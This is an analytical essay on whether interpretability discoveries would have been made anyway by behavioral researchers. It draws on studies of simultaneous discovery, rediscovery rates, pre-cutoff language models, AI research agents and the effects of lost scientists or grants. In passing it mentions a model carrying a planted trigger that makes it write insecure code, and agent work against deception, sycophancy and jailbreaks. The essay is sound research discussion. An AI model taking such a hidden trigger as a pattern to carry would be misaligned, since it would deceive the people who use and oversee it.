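An average rate of 3% could mean that every discovery has a 3% chance of being a multiple. It could also mean that one discovery in twenty is of a kind everybody is pursuing, and half of those are multiples, while only 0.5% of the others are. In the second case, the average is six times too high for most discoveries and far too low for the rest.

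The second case is closer to what Hill and Stein found. They predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before work began, such as how many papers already discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Structures that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Among the scientists Hagstrom studied, those who were more highly cited were also more likely to say that somebody had beaten them to a result.

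Scientists want to work on things that matter, and they have much the same information about what will matter. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of backup discoverers for ideas that look important beforehand. The ideas at risk of being missed are those that turn out to be important although few people expected it.

This is a limited argument for curiosity-driven work. A researcher who follows an unfashionable question has few rivals, so if the answer turns out to matter, most of its value is counterfactual. Usually the answer won't matter, which may be why nobody else was working on the question. Suppose a popular project is sure to produce a valuable result, but its discoverer adds only 20% of that value. An obscure project whose discoverer adds 90% would need about a 22% chance of an equally valuable result to do as well.

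The number of rivals also depends on how many people can do the work. Whitty noticed that simultaneous proofs often follow an "unlocking idea". In 2013, for example, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers, both building on a 2005 breakthrough by three other mathematicians. Simultaneous proofs are less likely when the work requires a technique that few people can use. In 1998 a doctoral student used a long, difficult technique to prove a well-known conjecture about coloring graphs. Only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered the technique, so Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof must have been very unlikely.

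### Twins within interpretability

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used very small networks to study how a model can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This work opened the way for later discoveries by giving other researchers a reason to try separating the features. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders could do this for small open language models. Less than a month later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published much the same result for a one-layer model.

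A project like that takes much longer than a month, so neither team can have copied the other's paper. But they were not fully independent. Both could draw on the 2022 work on overlapping features and on an interim report on sparse autoencoders that Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had posted in December 2022. Sharkey also co-wrote the September paper. The two teams found that the same method worked on different models, so this is a multiple if the discovery is that sparse autoencoders find readable features, and two singletons if it is a list of the features in one particular model. Huang's census could not have paired them, because Bricken and colleagues published on their own company's site.

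The discovery of steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction, is harder to count. Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022. Between May and October 2023, Turner and colleagues made them from the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts, Kenneth Li's group at Harvard shifted activations to make answers more truthful, and Zou and colleagues presented a broader version called representation engineering. All four groups made the discovery if it is only that adding a vector to the activations changes a model's behavior in a predictable way, though the later groups could have read about it first. If the discovery also includes how to compute the vector and what to use it for, each group made a different one.

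These cases are good evidence that particular interpretability groups are replaceable. If only one of the two teams had published, researchers would still have learned about sparse autoencoders, either from Cunningham's team that September or from Anthropic in October. But both teams belong to interpretability, so these cases don't show how replaceable the field is.

The counterfactual value of interpretability research depends on whether behavioral researchers would have learned the same things about models that interpretability researchers learned with sparse autoencoders. Only a discovery made by both an internal study and a behavioral study is evidence about this.

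The two kinds of multiple could occur at very different rates. Only people with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, so a company that keeps its weights private may have no outside rivals in interpretability. But thousands of people can prompt the same model, so the company's interpretability findings might be duplicated often outside the field and never within it. The reverse could be true for a model with public weights and a small group of enthusiasts.

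A match can be valuable even though it lowers the estimate of what either group added. Merton objects to the idea that all but one co-discoverer are superfluous, because a second discovery helps confirm the first and makes other scientists more likely to notice it. If the first discovery came from a sparse autoencoder, a match found by testing only the model's outputs would confirm it better than a second autoencoder paper, since a flaw in the autoencoder method could mislead both autoencoder teams but would be unlikely to affect the output tests.

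### How to count matches between the two fields

A census of such matches could follow Hill and Stein's. It would cover every claim that interpretability researchers made about a specific model over some period, in papers and in the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The people running the census would write each claim as one plain sentence that doesn't mention the method, such as "this model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024". They would have to choose the claims before looking for matches, to avoid repeating Ogburn and Thomas's mistake of starting from the famous pairs they remembered. They would also leave out behavior planted in a model for an experiment, like the trigger in this example, because whoever planted it already knew about it.

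Next, they would collect claims from behavioral studies of the same models and word them the same way. Two judges who didn't know which field each claim came from would decide which claims matched. A sensible test is whether either claim would have led a developer to the same decision. An automatic search like Kim and colleagues' would probably miss many of these matches, because it relies on later papers using both discoveries in similar ways, and interpretability and behavioral papers tend to have different readers.

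The judges would then need to establish whether either team knew of the other's findings. If a behavioral team started its tests after reading an interpretability paper, the match isn't independent. The opposite case may be common, since interpretability researchers often set out to explain behavior that somebody has already noticed. The judges can then credit the interpretability study with the explanation but not the discovery.

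Publication dates are a poor guide to whether more than one group made a discovery independently. The Protein Data Bank was useful for this because it recorded finished work before anyone else could see it. AI researchers could similarly deposit sealed, dated claims about a model before publishing them. This would also show when a team finished second and then rewrote its paper as a follow-up.

The estimated rate would be rough. If 6 of 200 interpretability findings had independent behavioral matches, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. Two hundred findings are also too few to learn much about the important ones separately, and the censuses of other sciences suggest that the important ones would have the most rival discoverers.

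A low rate could still mean either that behavioral researchers looked for the same things and failed to find them, or that they never looked. The census should therefore record how many behavioral teams had tested each model for the relevant kind of behavior. If a dozen had searched and found nothing, that would be fairly good evidence that the finding needed interpretability, but if none had searched, the missing match would be very weak evidence.

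## Estimating how long rediscovery would have taken

For an ordinary scientific paper, there is a 2% or 3% chance that a rival finishes at about the same time. The estimate of how long rediscovery would have taken depends on the period that chance covers, because a 3% chance over one year implies much closer competition than a 3% chance over five.

Let p be the chance that somebody else makes the discovery within a period of d years. If the rediscovery rate λ is constant, the chance that nobody does is e^(−λd), which must equal 1 − p. Solving for λ gives

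λ = −ln(1 − p)/d.

If p is 2.5% over a one-year project, λ is 0.025 per year. Half of such results would be rediscovered within 27 years, and the average wait would be 40 years.

Clancy uses this reasoning to estimate what happens when a researcher drops a one-year project and the rivals carry on. If the rivals still have a 2% or 3% chance of publishing the result each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years. If the project would have taken two years, the 2% or 3% applies to each two-year period instead, and the chance that nobody publishes the result rises to between 74% and 82%. For an important idea that many groups are pursuing, he supposes a yearly chance of 10%, which leaves only a 12% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years.

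| Chance that a rival finishes | Over | Half found within | Unfound after 3 years | Unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 years | 69 years | 97% | 82% |
| 3% | 2 years | 46 years | 96% | 74% |
| 2% | 1 year | 34 years | 94% | 67% |
| 3% | 1 year | 23 years | 91% | 54% |
| 10% | 1 year | 7 years | 73% | 12% |

The rows differ a great deal over 20 years, but the first four are almost the same over three years, which may be as long as a finding about a particular AI model stays useful.

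The right value of d depends on the data. Clancy uses the length of a project, which suits Hagstrom's survey because the scientists reported whether anybody had beaten them so far. In Hill and Stein's protein count, the second teams had finished all their work before they learned of the first team's result, so d should be the time between one team finishing and the others hearing about it. Their 2.9% then implies a 56% chance that nobody else solves a given protein within 20 years if that gap was a year, or a 31% chance if it was six months.

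Preprints mean that other AI groups hear of a discovery very soon after it is made. Suppose that for 1% of AI papers, another group independently finished the same work in the two weeks before it heard of the paper. The average wait for a rediscovery would then be about four years. If the same 1% were rediscovered over a year instead of two weeks, the average wait would be about a hundred years.

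### Mixing easy and hard ideas

All these figures assume that every idea has the same λ. Suppose instead that 90% of ideas have a 0.5% chance of rediscovery each year and the other 10% have a 25% chance. The average is still close to 3%, but about 81% of the ideas remain unfound after 20 years, compared with about 55% if every idea had the average rate.

The average chance of rediscovery falls over time because rivals find nearly all of the easy ideas in the first several years, leaving the hard ones. In this example, it falls from 3% in the first year to 1.1% in the sixth, although no single idea has become harder to find. Assuming that the rate from the first few years will hold would therefore greatly overestimate the number of later rediscoveries.

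The mixture makes little difference over a short period. After three years, 93% of the mixed ideas are still unfound, compared with 91% if all ideas were found at the average rate.

The estimate also changes if the easy ideas are more valuable. They often are, because people compete hardest over ideas that look important. If each easy idea is worth ten hard ones, the ideas still unfound after 20 years account for only 43% of the total value. Clancy thinks science in general is like this. He compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow in much the same place whoever did the research, but whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere.

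The rate can also change over time for a single idea. Clancy points out that a missed discovery may become easier to make as people fill in the knowledge around it, but researchers may also move on to other subjects and never come back. Twin discoveries can't show which is more likely, because they only record what rivals did in the year or two around the first discovery.

### Why publication hides the delay

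Counting how many discoveries somebody makes again within 20 years is an unreliable way to estimate how long rediscovery would have taken, because people who have read about a discovery have little reason to repeat it. In academia, most of the credit goes to whoever is first, and only the first inventor can get a patent. If nobody rediscovers a published result, it may have been hard to find, or everybody may already have known it.

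Patent records give a rough figure, because examiners write down which earlier patent blocked a new application. Clancy combined two sets of these records. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners later cited about 14% of 1.4 million American patents issued from 1999 to 2007 when rejecting a newer application for lack of novelty. Applicants can often narrow their claims and try again, so many of these rejections reflect only partial overlap. In Frakes and Wasserman's data on another 1.4 million applications, 56% were rejected for lack of novelty at some point and 32% never became patents. If lack of novelty caused all of those failures, 57% of novelty rejections (32/56) were fatal, and about 8% of patents (57% of 14%) permanently blocked a later application.

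That makes 8% a decade, or about 0.8% a year. Clancy treats this figure as an upper bound on this kind of reinvention but doesn't rely on it much. It leaves out everyone who found the earlier patent and gave up. It also includes people who knew about the earlier patent and tried to patent a near copy anyway.

A change in American patent law makes it possible to estimate how much disclosure reduces duplicate work. In 2000, the patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing. Previously, it had kept them secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues compared applicants just before and after the change and found that earlier disclosure cut the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones by 5% to 15%. So some inventors had been repeating work only because they couldn't see it, but most of the overlap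 continued after they could. AI researchers probably read each other's preprints more closely than inventors read patents. If so, publication stops a larger share of rival work in AI, which makes it harder to tell how long rediscovery would have taken.

### Communities that stopped hearing from each other

War and politics have occasionally cut scientists off from each other for years, leaving each side to look for the same things on its own. Clancy describes two studies of such breaks.

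Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They translated paper titles into English and measured how closely each one resembled the five most similar titles from its own side and from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to other American ones. After that, papers from the two sides became less similar every year until the war ended.

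If the next discoveries had been obvious to anyone who knew the field in 1914, both sides should have kept working on much the same topics. But titles only show what people worked on, and two groups can reach the same result from different topics. The war also gave each side new problems, so their topics would have diverged somewhat even if the journals had arrived on time.

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov developed important results in probability from the 1930s and built a school in Moscow. American mathematicians did far less in the areas this school worked in than the size of their community would suggest. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. He had already asked everyone in America he thought might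 help. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

This story shows that a delay of 20 years can happen, but people remember it because the delay was so long. Even if λ were 0.1, about 14% of discoveries would take more than 20 years to turn up again, so a large field would produce many such stories. There is also evidence against long delays. The collapse of the Soviet Union had a large effect on the job market for American mathematicians, but Clancy reads Borjas and Doran's results as showing no clear leap in the quality of mathematics, because total papers and citations changed little. He suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that the Americans may have found them on their own. He proposes taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never got out and looking for American counterparts. The gap between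 the dates of each matched pair would be an actual delay.

Secret software flaws allow a more direct measurement of rediscovery, because when an organization finds a flaw and tells nobody, others can keep looking for it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an organization holds 200 such flaws and outsiders report 12 of them within a year. The yearly chance of rediscovery is then at least 6%, and probably higher, because some outsiders will also have kept their discoveries secret.

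An AI company could run the same count on its interpretability findings. It would keep a batch of minor findings private for a year and see how many of them outside testers reported. Those testers would see only the model's outputs, so the count would estimate λ for behavioral research directly, which rates from biology or mathematics can't do. The company would use minor findings because withholding one about a dangerous model would be hard to justify, but serious findings would probably have a higher λ.

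### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

Researchers can't test whether people would rediscover something they already know, but they can test a language model trained only on text written before the discovery. In April 2026 David Duvenaud and two colleagues released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that is supposed to contain no information from after 1930. *Introducing talkie* proposes testing whether models like this can arrive at later ideas, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. If a model could arrive at one of these, somebody who had read what was available in 1930 could probably have done so too.

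The main difficulty is leakage, which occurs when later text gets into the training data. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that the model, talkie, identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933 to 1937. The leaked text may also have described inventions such as the helicopter.

One way to check for leakage is to ask the model about events after its training cutoff and see whether it answers correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such a test, with questions on 2,344 historical events from before and after the cutoff. The test works only if the model can answer the earlier questions, since a model that can't answer any of the questions will appear free of leakage whether or not it is. Even a correct answer about an earlier event could have come from a modern account of it.

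A model can also know less than its cutoff date implies. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a nominal cutoff of 1840. Its developers measured how well the model predicted historical annals about each year, and found that its knowledge faded gradually, starting well before 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of its later material stop at 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's until 1856. The model therefore knows less about the 1820s and 1830s than a scholar living in 1840 would have. If such a model fails to make a discovery, the reason may only be that it lacks what was common knowledge at the time.

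Interpretability is much too recent to study with a model whose training data ends in 1930. *SciTBERT* (2026) comes closer, with a separate model trained on scientific papers, patents and web text for every year from 2013 to 2025. It trains each model from scratch and rebuilds the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, to keep out later vocabulary. But these are small models that learn by filling in missing words, and they can't carry out a research project.

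The models that can carry out a rediscovery experiment have usually been trained on almost everything published. Some researchers compensate by controlling what the model can look up. *IdeaScientist* (2026) let an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) retrieve only papers from before January 1, 2026. It also gave each of five models the titles of ten later papers, asked what was in them, and found no reliable recall. Ten papers is a small sample, so a model that recognized none of them might still know up to a quarter of the rest. *IdeaScientist* warns that the check doesn't prove the models were unaware of the papers.

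In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology, so that a model can't simply match the words, though it may still recognize the puzzle. *InquiTree* (2026) suggests that memory helps a good deal, because agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended than on earlier ones, although the later papers may also have been harder. Since a current model may remember a famous discovery, asking it to repeat that discovery will probably give too short an estimate of the delay.

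Even a perfectly clean model would only give a success rate per attempt. Converting that to λ, which is a rate per year, requires knowing how many attempts people would have made each year. If 2% of attempts succeed, λ is about 1 with 50 comparable attempts a year and about 0.1 with five, and historians rarely know how many people tried. The success rate also depends on how the question is worded. Asking a 1930 model for a machine that copies documents with static electricity gives away most of Carlson's idea, but asking for a useful invention does not point it toward copying.

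### Rediscovering something nobody has published

Researchers can avoid leakage altogether by choosing a discovery that isn't public yet. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

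The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, almost entirely without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but they dropped them after small, weak tests and settled for something less interesting. One agent, studying the personas that language models adopt, had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

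As a test of rediscovery, this suggests that coming up with the first idea was fairly easy and that the hard part was knowing what to do when it didn't work at once. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. But three failures on two questions can't rule out a fairly high success rate. If each run had a 60% chance of success, all three would fail about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

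A low success rate per run might not mean a long delay, because agents can make many more attempts than people can. If 5% of runs succeeded and laboratories made 120 runs a year on the same question, λ would be about 6 and the average wait about two months. At $3,000 a run, a year of runs would cost $360,000 plus computing. Someone would still have to pick out the six good papers from the 114 bad ones. The agents' internal AI reviewers rejected every draft, but both final papers deserved rejection, so this doesn't show whether the reviewers would recognize a good one.

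Agents could also make rediscovery slower. The other question was how to detect when a model's new data no longer resembles its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the paper's authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". If laboratories publish many confident negative results like this, some researchers will believe them and stop looking.

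### When the problem comes with a score

Agents do far better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and saw how it scored on public benchmarks.

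For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Model use over that time cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

The comparison favors the agents in several ways. They could learn from about 150 scored attempts, whereas the people could submit an idea but not revise it. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also probably partly due to luck. In Anthropic's summary, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception and people achieved 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals, and the best one came much closer to the agents' score. Chen and colleagues present the result not as a direct contest but as evidence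 that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

For estimating delays, the fact that the agents needed only hours matters more than who won. Suppose an interpretability researcher finds a better way to reduce sycophancy. If agents could find an equally good method in an afternoon, the researcher has saved only the time until somebody would have thought to ask them to look for one. That delay could still be months, but it depends more on people's priorities than on the difficulty of the problem.

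Behavioral agents, by contrast, would have to search for a hidden trigger without a score to guide them, because nobody can measure progress toward removing a trigger that nobody knows about. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark for agents to improve against. Kirgis's results give little reason to expect quick success on research that open-ended. An interpretability result that reveals a new problem is therefore likely to save more time than one that offers a better fix for a problem people already measure.

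Automation also means that λ is no longer constant. The chance that a result is still unfound then depends on the total of all the rates up to that time:

P(T > t) = exp(−∫ λ(s) ds), from s = 0 to t.

Suppose λ starts at 0.1 per year and doubles every year, which is an invented pace. Half of such results would then turn up within 2.5 years, compared with 6.9 years if λ stayed constant. If λ starts at 0.025, the time falls from 28 years to 4.3. The time shortens most for ideas that people would otherwise have taken decades to find, and the two results end up less than two years apart despite a fourfold difference in their starting rates. The effect is milder over a three-year window, where the discoverer's share of the value falls from 86% to 74% for the result that starts at 0.1.

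Those figures describe interpretability's counterfactual value only if agents would speed up just as much without interpretability. Chen's agents used interpretability in at least two cases. To counter jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to an internal direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Interpretability researchers had identified that direction in 2024. To counter sycophancy, the agents used activation steering to produce cleaner training examples.

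Chen and colleagues tested the agents on sycophancy with and without the literature review, running each version only once. The agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score with the review and 21% without it. Removing only the interpretability papers would address the question more directly, but Claude Opus 4.8 has presumably read many of them in training, so its agents might still use steering from memory.

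## Whether other researchers would have done the work

How long a discovery would have been delayed without the people who made it depends partly on whether others would have done the work. Economists have studied this by looking at what happens after a scientist dies mid-career, a government dismisses its academics, or a funder narrowly rejects an application. If other people soon do the missing work, the researcher who would have done it was replaceable.

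### Measuring what a loss changed

Counting papers before and after a loss isn't enough, because research topics grow and shrink for many reasons. Economists therefore find a similar topic that lost nobody and subtract its change. This is a difference-in-differences estimate:

effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before),

where T is the yearly output of the affected topic and C is that of the comparison topic.

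Suppose a topic produces 40 papers a year until its leading scientist dies and 38 a year afterward, while a similar topic grows from 40 to 44. If the first topic would otherwise have grown as much as the second, the death reduced its output by six papers a year, or 14% of the 44 it would have produced. A simple before-and-after count would show a loss of only two papers a year.

The estimate assumes that both topics would have grown equally if the scientist had lived. Economists can check whether the topics grew equally before the death, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate also assumes that the death doesn't affect the comparison topic. If the scientist's students all move into that topic, its output rises because of the death, and the estimate overstates the damage.

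### When a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors and matched nearly all of them with researchers at a similar career stage whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. The coauthors' output, weighted by how often each paper's journal is cited, fell by 5% to 8% and never recovered.

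Few of these coauthors were in the middle of a project with the star. On average, they had last published with the star more than nine years earlier. Coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost more than others, but coauthors of stars with ties to government grant panels did not lose more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars mattered mainly as a source of ideas. If so, a count of a star's own papers understates what the star contributed.

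The effect on people who had never worked with the star was quite different. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent scientists had been active before they died, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of living stars. They estimated

E[papers] = exp(β₁ · After + β₂ · After · Lost + effects of the year, the subfield's age and the subfield itself).

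*Lost* is 1 for subfields whose star died. *After* becomes 1 in the year after the death, and each comparison subfield uses the death date from the subfield it is matched to. β₂ is therefore a difference-in-differences estimate on a logarithmic scale, and 100 × (e^β₂ − 1) converts it to a percentage change.

| Authors of the papers | β₂ | Change in yearly papers |
|---|---|---|
| The star's former collaborators | −0.232 | −20.7% |
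| Everyone else | 0.082 | +8.6% |
| All authors | 0.051 | +5.2% |

The total could rise because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. But the estimate for all authors is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 11%.

Most of the additional papers came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Many of their papers were important, and the number in the most-cited 1% of the literature rose by 38%. Outsiders mainly entered subfields that had lost an especially eminent star. Hardly any of the stars had recently sat on grant panels or edited journals, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had simply been reluctant to challenge them.

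These counts exclude the star's own papers, so they don't show that newcomers made up for what the star would have written. The newcomers also did different work, since all of the growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield. A funder who cared about the number of good papers could reasonably call these stars replaceable, but someone who needed a particular result from them might have waited a long time.

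### When a university loses its scientists

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at these universities from 1925 to 1938 and reports no evidence that those who kept their jobs became less productive when they lost colleagues at their own university.

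Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings to wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

The two results are compatible. The scientists who stayed carried on with their own work but did not take over the work of those who had gone, and the departments didn't find equally good replacements. Both results also fit the evidence from sudden deaths, in which the loss spread among people who worked on similar ideas, wherever they were.

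But a department's loss overstates the loss to science, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their research elsewhere. Similarly, when an interpretability researcher moves from one AI company to another, the first company may lose a great deal while the field loses almost nothing.

### When an application narrowly fails

Funders often rank applications and pay for them in order until the money runs out. Applicants just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

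To estimate whether other researchers would have done the work, a funder needs to follow the applicants it rejected. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) points out that most studies of whether reviewers' scores predict success have outcomes only for funded applications.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied successful and unsuccessful applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren attribute this small effect to unsuccessful applicants finding money elsewhere.

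Newer European evidence is similar. In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) tracked 2007–2013 applicants to the European Research Council for up to nine years. Near the funding cutoff, winning had no statistically significant effect on the number or quality of publications. IZA, which published the study, reports one exception, for early-career grants in physics, and says winners were more likely to get other EU grants.

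A rejected researcher usually continues to publish. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* found that applicants rejected by a Dutch scheme that paid for researchers to work abroad were as likely as winners to stay in academia. But if a second funder supports a rejected researcher, it has less money for somebody else, and comparing winners with rejected applicants doesn't account for that person's lost project.

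Rejection may also change who keeps applying. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs. Early winners got more money later, largely because they applied more often, according to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025) reported that people who narrowly missed out often produced more highly cited work, but RoRI's own summary describes little robust evidence for this. Even if their work was more highly cited, that may be because the weaker applicants gave up, leaving a stronger group to compare with the winners.

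Junior researchers may be less able to wait for another grant. The Good Science Project, a research policy group, summarizes evidence that when a laboratory's only large NIH grant was renewed more than 30 days late, its graduate students and postdocs were more likely to have no job later, at the university or anywhere else.

None of these studies measures discoveries. The funding studies count papers and citations, but a researcher who loses a grant could publish just as much on another topic. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) describes the effect of grants on the direction of research as "very poorly understood". The study of subfields after a star scientist's death measures direction, but only by the topics and references of papers.

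### Losing one group and losing all of them

In all of these cases, most of the surrounding field survived. Outsiders could enter a dead scientist's subfield because other biologists were working in related areas, and rejected applicants could find funding elsewhere because other funders still supported biology.

Adding up the effects of losing each research group on its own doesn't give the effect of losing the whole field. Suppose 20 groups each have an independent 15% chance of making a discovery this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 96.1%. Removing one group lowers it to 95.4%, a drop of 0.7 percentage points. Twenty times that drop is about 14 points, but removing all 20 groups lowers the chance to zero, a drop of about 96 points.

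Evidence about researchers' deaths and about grants gives a reasonable idea of what would happen if one interpretability group closed, but very little idea of how well behavioral researchers, who lack access to activations, would do if every such group closed. An estimate for the whole field therefore needs a model of how behavioral researchers would have done the work.

Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings on subfields to sciences in which a handful of large teams do most of the work. That warning applies to interpretability research on the most advanced models. If a company that keeps its weights private closes its interpretability team, other companies may have plenty of capable people but be unable to take over the work without those weights.

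### What the same people would have produced elsewhere

Replaceability also depends on what interpretability researchers would have done in another field. The net value of the field is

net value = F − D,

where F is what its findings added and D is what the same people and money would have added elsewhere. Both terms need a correction for what others would have done anyway. If an interpretability researcher would otherwise have written a behavioral paper that somebody else was about to publish, giving up that paper cost very little.

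Equally good findings can have a positive or negative net value. In this invented example, F is always 30 units, but the share of the field's effort that would have gone into behavioral research varies, and so does the amount that the field's whole effort would have added there.

| Share of effort that would have moved | Value if all of it had moved | D | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 10 | +20 |
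| 50% | 40 | 20 | +10 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | −10 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | −10 |

The table assigns no value to what the rest of the effort would have produced elsewhere. Some of the people involved might instead have worked on making AI models more capable. A funder who considers faster progress harmful would count that work as a negative contribution to D, which raises the net value of interpretability. Behavioral research probably also has diminishing returns, so the first ten people to move into it might add much more than the last ten.

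F and D also affect each other. If behavioral researchers would make interpretability's discoveries at a rate λ of 0.5 per year, the field adds 52% of the discoveries' gross value over a three-year window. If interpretability researchers moved to behavioral work and doubled that rate, the share would fall to 32%. An estimate that uses the higher rate to reduce F should not count the same rediscoveries again in D.

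There is little direct evidence about D for interpretability, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described what it gained by changing its methods. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, and in December 2025 announced that it would choose problems by how much they could help make advanced AI safe and use whatever methods worked.

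In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda said his team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve scores for how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda said of that work, "I honestly don't think I learned that much." The team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behavior, but they did worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

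On that account, F was small for the first half of 2024, and the main loss was the other work the team could have done. But the later tests may have kept other teams from making the same mistake, and F should include that benefit. The benefit could be large if several teams would otherwise have spent another year on the same scores.

Nanda also thinks interpretability researchers can contribute outside their specialty, because they have experience investigating why a model did something and know how easily such investigations go wrong. His team was already reading transcripts of Gemini 3's training, which is behavioral research. If its members are good at this, D is larger than it would be for people who could only study activations. But Nanda is a team leader arguing for his own decision, and he gave no measure of how the two kinds of work compared.

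### DeepMind's change of direction as a natural experiment

When a leading team leaves a busy research topic, what other researchers do next can show how replaceable the team was. A study of DeepMind's change could look at the topic or at the people who left it.

A study of this topic would compare the affected areas of sparse autoencoder research, where DeepMind had published a lot, with areas that had grown at a similar rate but where it had published little. It would count papers and, more usefully, new findings about particular models. Counting DeepMind's former coauthors separately from everyone else would show whether outsiders moved in, as they did after the deaths of eminent biologists.

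To assess the people, the study would compare team members with researchers elsewhere who had similar records and kept working on sparse autoencoders. Judges who didn't know which group had produced a finding could rate whether it would have changed a developer's decision. This comparison would estimate what the team gained or lost by moving, which is closer to D.

The biggest difficulty is that DeepMind chose to leave, partly because it had evidence that sparse autoencoders were disappointing. Other teams could read that evidence and leave too, whereas a scientist's sudden death gives other biologists no evidence about whether the scientist's topic is promising. If other teams did leave, output would fall sharply, and a careless researcher would mistake their lack of interest for an inability to replace DeepMind.

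In its announcement, DeepMind urged other interpretability researchers to choose their projects in the same way, so some people in the comparison groups may also have changed direction. The date of the change is also unclear, because the team had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders before it announced the wider change. A study could compare the period before the team decided on that reduction with the period after the announcement and leave out the months in between, but new models appear every few months, and researchers' interests change with them.

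No such study seems to exist yet, and the ten months since December 2025 are too short for a convincing one. Suppose the affected and comparison topics each had 150 papers in the ten months before the change and 150 in the ten months after. The estimated effect would be zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −27% to +38%, even if papers appeared independently at random. Detecting an increase as small as the 8.6% that followed the deaths of eminent biologists would require about 2,300 papers in each of the four counts. The effect on those biologists' coauthors took three or four years to become statistically significant.

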